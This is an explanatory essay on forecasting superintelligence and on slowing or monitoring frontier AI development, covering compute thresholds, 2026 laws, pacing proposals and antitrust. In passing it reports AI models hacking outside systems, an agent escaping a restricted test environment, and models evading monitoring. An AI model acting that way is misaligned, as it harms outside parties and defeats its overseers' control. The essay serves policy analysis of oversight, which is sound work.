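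But people don't need an agreed alarm before they act. Chan and colleagues call for urgent preparation while admitting that much remains uncertain. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, so governments could choose a somewhat arbitrary trigger and rehearse a response to it. Yudkowsky doubts this would work because he thinks anyone competent enough to respond well would already be preparing.

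The lack of warning needn't mean that forecasters have made a mistake. Another reader imagined rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the roll that shows a 1. If AGI depends on a breakthrough that is about equally likely every year, even a perfect forecaster would predict about the same wait each year until the breakthrough happened.

### Forecasts that change the date

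A forecast of superintelligence could change when it arrives, whereas an astronomer's prediction has no effect on an eclipse. Forecasting an early date might attract investors and speed up AI development, or alarm governments into slowing it down. McDonough thinks something like this happened to Marx, because capitalists learned from his books what was wrong with capitalism, and this helped them prevent the revolution he predicted.

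Sometimes any single date that forecasters publish will be wrong. Suppose superintelligence would take four years if nobody intervened, but a government will delay it by three years if the official forecast is under five years. If the forecast is under five years, the government acts and superintelligence takes seven. If the forecast is five years or more, the government does nothing and it takes four.

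A gradual reaction is easier to predict. If the government instead imposes a delay equal to half the amount by which the forecast falls short of eight years, a forecast of five years and four months comes true. Forecasters can find that date only if they know how the government will react. If they don't know, they can give a separate forecast for each response, such as four years without a delay and seven with one. The AI Futures Project's practice of assuming no deliberate slowdown is therefore sensible, though it leaves out the effect of a slowdown, which people also want to know.

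Eth and Davidson suggest that public reactions could even hold f close to 1. During the COVID pandemic, many countries imposed restrictions when infections rose and dropped them when infections fell, so each infected person infected about one other for long periods. Forecasters had expected that number to settle clearly above or below one. People might similarly restrain AI when it seemed to be moving too fast and ease the restraints when it slowed. The comparison assumes they would have time to react, which they might not if doublings took only weeks.

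Some forecasters hope to be wrong. Eth and Davidson say that one of their main reasons for writing was to alert people so that they could change course. If governments listened and AI slowed down, the forecast would miss its date because the warning had worked, but the miss would look the same as one caused by bad forecasting.

It is also hard to say what would happen without intervention. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that we can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike by assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no equivalent baseline, because people build it and much of what makes it safer also makes it a better product.

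### Are such uncertain forecasts any use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use records of similar events, as an insurer does, but nothing like superintelligence has happened before. The second is to calculate it from a reliable theory, as a physicist can, but no such theory of AI progress exists. The third is personal judgement, and they call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

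Forecasters' judgements vary. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent. A good record on other questions doesn't show whom to believe. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never gives less than 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that under one common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

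They also object on political grounds. Restrictions on AI would burden people who may reasonably reject the forecast behind them, and a government owes those people a better explanation than a guess. They prefer policies that would help across a wide range of risk levels, even if the risk is negligible.

Their argument is weaker against forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability. They consider such forecasts more achievable and more meaningful, because forecasters can build a track record on them. The scoring problem is also less serious, since it concerns very small probabilities and most forecasts of AGI within ten or 20 years are well above 1 percent. But superintelligence fits neither category well. Forecasters can follow measurable progress towards it, but they have no past arrivals to learn from and no agreed definition.

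*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (Hickman, 2024), whose author worked at Metaculus, replies directly that everybody makes forecasts anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk is itself a prediction. Numbers make such beliefs easier to compare and revise, whereas people disagree about what words like "negligible" mean. Hickman's example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus put the probability at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent two weeks before the invasion, when commentators were still contradicting one another. The example shows that numbers can be useful, but wars have many precedents, so it doesn't answer the objection that superintelligence has none.

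Decisions imply probabilities, at least roughly. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if superintelligence arrived within ten years. It is worth buying if the chance of arrival in that time is above 2 percent. A government that refuses is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it has never named a figure. It doesn't need a precise forecast, because the precaution is worth buying whether the chance is 10 percent or 50.

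The uncertainty matters more for a more expensive measure. One that costs $10 billion and brings the same benefit is worth taking only if the chance is above 20 percent, and we can't tell whether it is from forecasts that range from 5 to 50 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly worried about drastic measures of this kind, while Hickman's argument works best for cheap ones, so they disagree less than they seem to.

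Yudkowsky offers a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. They should imagine that everyone accepted a 50 percent chance of AGI within some number of years and agreed on the right response. If they would then feel comfortable with that response, their real worry is looking foolish. The test may reveal someone's motives, but it doesn't show that the response is good.

Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth may be accelerating, the median date may not be very useful for decisions. The rest of the distribution can still rule out some plans. For example, Lifland's August forecast gave even odds of an automated coder by January 2030. On that forecast, a safety law that takes effect in 2032 would probably come too late, and a research fund that spends all its money by the end of 2029 would have a 50% chance of running out before the automated coder arrives. If Lifland's dates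 are ten years too early, the law would probably arrive in time, but the fund would be even more likely to run out too soon.

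## Can AI development be monitored or restrained when many actors take part?

A developer that slows down while its rivals carry on loses customers, investors and staff, and the rivals soon build the same AI anyway. All the developers might prefer that everybody slowed down, but each does best by continuing while the others slow down. This is the main argument that nobody can restrain AI, and Vinge's claim that someone else will always build it first is an early version.

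An agreement to restrain AI development becomes more fragile as the number of developers grows. Suppose it collapses if a single capable developer breaks it, and each has a 95 percent chance of keeping it, independently of the others. With five developers, the agreement has a 77 percent chance of surviving, but with 50 the chance is only 8 percent. Only groups that could build a dangerous system count, which excludes most of the world's AI researchers for now. But the number of capable groups grows every year as the cost of reaching any given ability falls.

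Governments also can't take back published methods or open-weight models, so if a rule comes a year late, the open-weight models released during that year will stay in circulation for good.

### Would a lasting ban need a police state?

If training methods keep improving, someone might eventually train a dangerous AI on a home computer. Critics of a long ban argue that governments could then enforce it only by monitoring every computer in the world, and that an authority able to do so might become a permanent tyranny.

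A rough calculation shows how soon a single gaming chip could match the result of a large training run. A chip that does 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 32,000 years for a run of 10^26 operations. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same result to a third each year, then after about nine and a half years the chip could produce that result in one year. If they cut it to a tenth each year, this would be possible after four and a half years.

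These figures leave out faster chips, which would bring the date forward, and the limited memory of home computers, which would push it back. Small computers may also gain less from new methods than large ones, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the Transformer. An effective ban would also slow the improvement, because money and researchers would leave the field.

Supporters of a ban reply that governments can watch data centres instead of homes. Training a modern AI takes a great many specialised chips working close together, according to *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Only a few manufacturers make these chips, using machines from ASML. If governments closed the biggest data centres and stopped production of the most advanced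 chips, most people "wouldn't even notice the difference". But the page says that this will work only if governments act soon, and that it is already harder than it would have been in 2020 or 2023.

*Why a research ban?*, from the same website, accepts the point about home computers and concludes that governments should ban research into more efficient algorithms as well. It guesses that making it illegal to publish such work would deter 99.9 percent of people and nearly all companies, and that police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest. If 100,000 people can do this research, 100 would remain undeterred, though they would have to work in secret and without large budgets.

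The critics are partly right, because banning the publication of ideas would be far more intrusive than limiting data centres. How right they are depends mostly on how long the restrictions have to last. Governments could probably enforce a limit on large data centres for several years without monitoring or restricting people's laptops, but nobody can promise that for 50 years.

### Technologies that societies have held back

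Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists technologies that people have delayed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy, to dispute the common assumption that nobody can stop a valuable technology. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Even without a formal agreement, countries have barely pursued genetic changes to human embryos, and a scientist who made such changes in China went to prison.

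Several of these cases are open to dispute. Nobody in the United States began building a nuclear power plant between 1978 and 2013, and many people attribute this to regulation. But the plants had also become very expensive, and other countries went on building them. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly kept developing them. Treaties have probably helped keep the number of countries with nuclear weapons to about ten, but they didn't prevent the superpowers from building enormous arsenals.

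The comparison with AI is weakest for forbidden technologies that offered little immediate gain. A country that cloned people would wait decades for any benefit, whereas AI already earns companies tens of billions of dollars a year. Grace argues that economic forces are often weaker than people think, and notes that Alexander Fleming saw in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Economic forces may be weak for neglected ideas, but AI already attracts substantial investment.

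Her other arguments are stronger. She argues that incomplete or temporary restraint can still have value, since a delay of a few years may be useful even if somebody eventually builds the technology. She adds that people can coordinate without a world government, through professional norms, funders' choices, or rules about publication. For instance, Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged for physicists to keep nuclear research out of the journals so that it wouldn't help Germany.

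### What monitoring would consist of

An agreement can survive a temptation to cheat if cheating doesn't pay. Suppose a company would gain G by secretly breaking a limit, monitors would catch it with probability p, and the penalty is F. Cheating is a bad bet if

p × F > G.

If the gain is $10 billion and monitors have a 50 percent chance of catching the company, the penalty must exceed $20 billion, or $100 billion if they have only a 10 percent chance. Imperfect monitoring can therefore be useful, as long as the penalties are large enough.

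| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records of chip sales and locations | Who has how many chips, and where | Doesn't show what the chips are doing |
| Reports of large training runs | Who is training a large model, and with how much compute | Relies on the developer's honesty |
| Inspections | Whether the hardware and computer logs match the reports | Needs access and expert inspectors |
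| Staff interviews | Why progress is speeding up, and what researchers expect next | Staff may be mistaken or guarded |
| Whistleblower protection | Problems that managers are hiding | Needs someone who knows and is willing to speak |

The methods work much better together. If records show that a company has 100,000 chips, those chips can supply 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the company's reports account for only 150 million, inspectors know to ask about the other 66 million. All of these methods work best on large, concentrated projects, and smaller or scattered efforts are harder to see.

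Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record all its computing jobs in a database, with the chip-hours and purpose of each, and that independent auditors check the records. The company would then publish the share of its compute that goes to improving AI's capabilities rather than to serving customers or safety research. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to cheat, but they argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent.

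If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, it would have been about 100,000 H100s for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Barnett projects that the typical training innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000. Auditors could therefore confirm that a company had moved most of its chips to other work, but they might miss a sizeable research programme.

Records also don't show what a company expects to happen next. Amodei wants evaluators inside each company, whom he compares to the supervisors regulators sometimes station in banks, and they could ask about this. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic showed how much interviews can add, and how much the public loses if the company can redact the results.

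Sometimes only employees know that something is wrong. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Neither a chip register nor a report of a training run would have revealed those warnings.

### What the law required in 2026

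The laws in force in 2026 require reports and some protection for whistleblowers, but little inspection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state and give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of that size.

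The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide sales. A company with sales of $65 billion could be fined about $2 billion, which might influence its decisions in a way that California's penalty wouldn't.

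Neither law creates a register of chips or puts permanent evaluators inside companies. A 2023 executive order required companies to report large training runs to the American government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles California's law, is due to take effect in 2027.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week in June when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a plan for federal rules, and two members of Congress from opposite parties had a draft of a bill called the Great American AI Act. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argued that the pace of AI innovation should be decided democratically, not by any single laboratory.

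Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also backs three chip bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The Chip Security bill would help with monitoring because it aims to make exported chips traceable.

### How long does a compute threshold stay useful?

SB 53 and the AI Act both use compute to determine which models they cover, because developers know how much compute they have used before they know what a model can do. But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. If methods become three times as efficient each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 10^25 in 2027 and 10^24 in 2029. A threshold that stays at 10^26 would miss these later models, even though they are just as capable.

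This already seems to be happening. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and many far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rule that applied a 10^26 threshold to each training run separately would have missed most of them. SB 53 also counts compute from later stages of training, so whether it covers a model can depend on how the developer adds up that compute.

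A fixed threshold also covers more developers over time, because everyone's budgets are growing. If spending on training compute grows fivefold a year across the industry, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute crosses any fixed threshold about three years after the leader. Regulators then have many more companies to supervise, while developers become able to produce the abilities that worried regulators with less compute than the threshold.

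Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve. Cutting it to a third each year would keep it at roughly the same level of ability, but the developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would cross it after only 1.7 years (log(100)/log(15)). Or they could cover every run at least a tenth as large as the biggest in the world. That would keep the number of covered companies small, but with the same growth rates, developers could train a model with any particular ability outside the rule about ten months after that ability first appeared.

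A government that wants to slow the most advanced AI can use a compute threshold that rises with the frontier. One that wants to keep an existing ability from spreading needs a threshold that falls over time and a growing staff of inspectors. Either government could use compute only to decide which models to examine more closely, then base any further action on tests of those models.

### From an open letter to a White House accord

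In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the American government to help develop the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. Amodei and Pachocki were among those who signed.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as choosing how fast AI develops and adjusting the speed to how well society is coping. A pause, by contrast, stops progress completely and later restarts it. Leicht thinks pacing is a popular idea but that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. Supporters can therefore promise benefits that pacing may not bring, while opponents attack measures that nobody has proposed.

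Amodei called for pacing AI development in September. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. By 2026 he considered the models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of badly behaved AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

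On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) sets out its terms in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is supposed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the work. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. It doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

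Some critics don't want AI companies to be in charge of pacing at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed new rules for everyone. This is a good reason for someone else to write and enforce the rules, though it doesn't show that Amodei's rules are bad.

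### Should the limit be on pretraining loss?

In November, Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI's behaviour well enough. Altman and Brockman then endorsed the idea on OpenAI's behalf. They said the company had stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that stopping had carried "a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't.

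Loss has some advantages as a limit because it is a single number that developers already measure, and it is available before the later stages of training begin. But Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, raised three objections, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports with figures.

First, loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

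He also thinks companies could easily game the measure by training a model in a way that worsens its loss without making it less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains one, though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick at once, but they might struggle with subtler ones, or with a company that had honest reasons to change its training method.

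Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

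Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better methods while a limit was in force. If methods improve threefold a year, a company that had obeyed the limit for a year could use the whole threefold gain as soon as the limit ended. Somebody might also steal the unused methods. If gw is right that OpenAI's loss fell so quickly in 2026 because the company was applying a backlog of improvements, a similarly rapid fall could follow a slowdown.

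Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal if an independent body enforces it. They would rather have an imperfect limit that people can improve than none. They would also limit research into better pretraining methods. They think reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn one of today's models into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a limit on loss would come too late. Kaplan's objections are likewise reasons to measure other things besides loss, as Pachocki had proposed.

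### How much time would pacing buy?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and that limits how fast AI improves itself and how fast the frontier advances. To slow self-improvement, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to develop the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version and has delayed a pretraining run by six weeks.

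The AI Futures Project has estimated how much each measure would delay AI progress. The first three estimates come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The last is from a blog post by Larsen and Dean (2026) summarising their plan to move compute away from capabilities research.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks later | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
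| 14-day waiting period for each model | 2 weeks until a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period for each model | 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for the same two milestones |
| At most 15 percent of compute for capabilities research | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

Waiting periods delay progress less than one might expect because researchers keep working with older models. Moving compute delays it more because it takes away something researchers need every day. These estimates are rough, and the group's August forecasts had badly underestimated how much AI was speeding up research. The ranking of the measures is more credible than the exact delays.

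Another option is to let a company proceed only if it can convince outside auditors that its model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Westover also says nobody knows how to show that a very capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Lifland agrees that such judgements will be contested, but would still rather the government made them than the companies.

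### Can rivals legally slow down together?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less or hold back better products, because customers lose out. An agreement to develop AI more slowly looks much like such an agreement, even if its purpose is safety. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

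*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an antitrust investigation may discourage companies even from cooperation that clearly benefits the public, such as joint safety tests. According to an article in Lawfare, the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. The article quotes a leading company saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Its rivals may be waiting for the same assurance, but antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to discuss it.

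The dispute reached the courts within days of Amodei's first essay. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The lawsuit gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise silence, even though filing it doesn't establish that the leaders' statements were illegal.

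Companies' antitrust risk probably depends on who makes the decision to pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways for developers to pause when tests find dangerous abilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire the same auditor and accept its decision, or obey a law that requires them to pause. An agreement among competitors carries the most obvious antitrust risk, and a legal duty carries the least. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki's plan would have companies individually adopt common limits. That is safer than signing a contract, though a court might still ask whether the companies had secretly agreed.

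### Limits that don't need a date

Most of these proposals depend on what AI can do rather than on the year. OpenAI's loss could reach 0.70 within months or take more than a year, depending on which trend continues. A limit at 0.70 would apply at the right moment in either case, without anyone having to decide which forecast to believe. Similarly, a rule about AI that can do a month of research alone would work whether such AI arrived in 2027 or 2040.

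Regulators would still need to know roughly how fast AI is improving, because they can't test it continuously. If an ability rises by g points a year, tests take place every m years and the measurement could be off by e points, the limit should be at least

g × m + e

points below the level that would be dangerous. On Anthropic's index, which METR found rising by about 29 points a year, testing every three months requires a margin of about seven points plus measurement error. At the earlier pace of 15 points a year, about four would have been enough. A doubling in the pace between two tests could therefore use up the whole margin, which is Westover's worry about the brakes. More frequent testing is one remedy, and a lower limit is another.

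This type of rule also doesn't work for an ability that nobody measures. If Steven Byrnes is right that a new approach could suddenly outperform language models, tests designed for language models might give no warning, and a limit on pretraining loss wouldn't apply to a system that isn't pretrained.

### Who would stay outside?

No Chinese developer signed the White House accord. Voluntary limits at American companies also wouldn't bind military projects or anyone who improves an open-weight model. A compute threshold would exempt most universities and start-ups, which is sensible as long as they can't build anything near the frontier.

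*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. But if the leaders stood still, a follower with a tenth of their compute would probably catch up within a year, based on the rough growth rates used earlier. That is enough time for some safety research, but less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

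This is the main disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and wants to slow down while keeping China behind through chip controls. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make superintelligence safe, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing. The American and Chinese governments have taken a small step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it is only for sharing information.

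Governments could also reduce the number of actors by merging the Western developers into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds that this would probably reduce racing between Western companies, and that a single project might be easier to protect from theft. But China might respond by speeding up or trying harder to steal the results, and competitors would no longer be there to expose each other's mistakes. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, because it would give too much power to whoever controlled the project.
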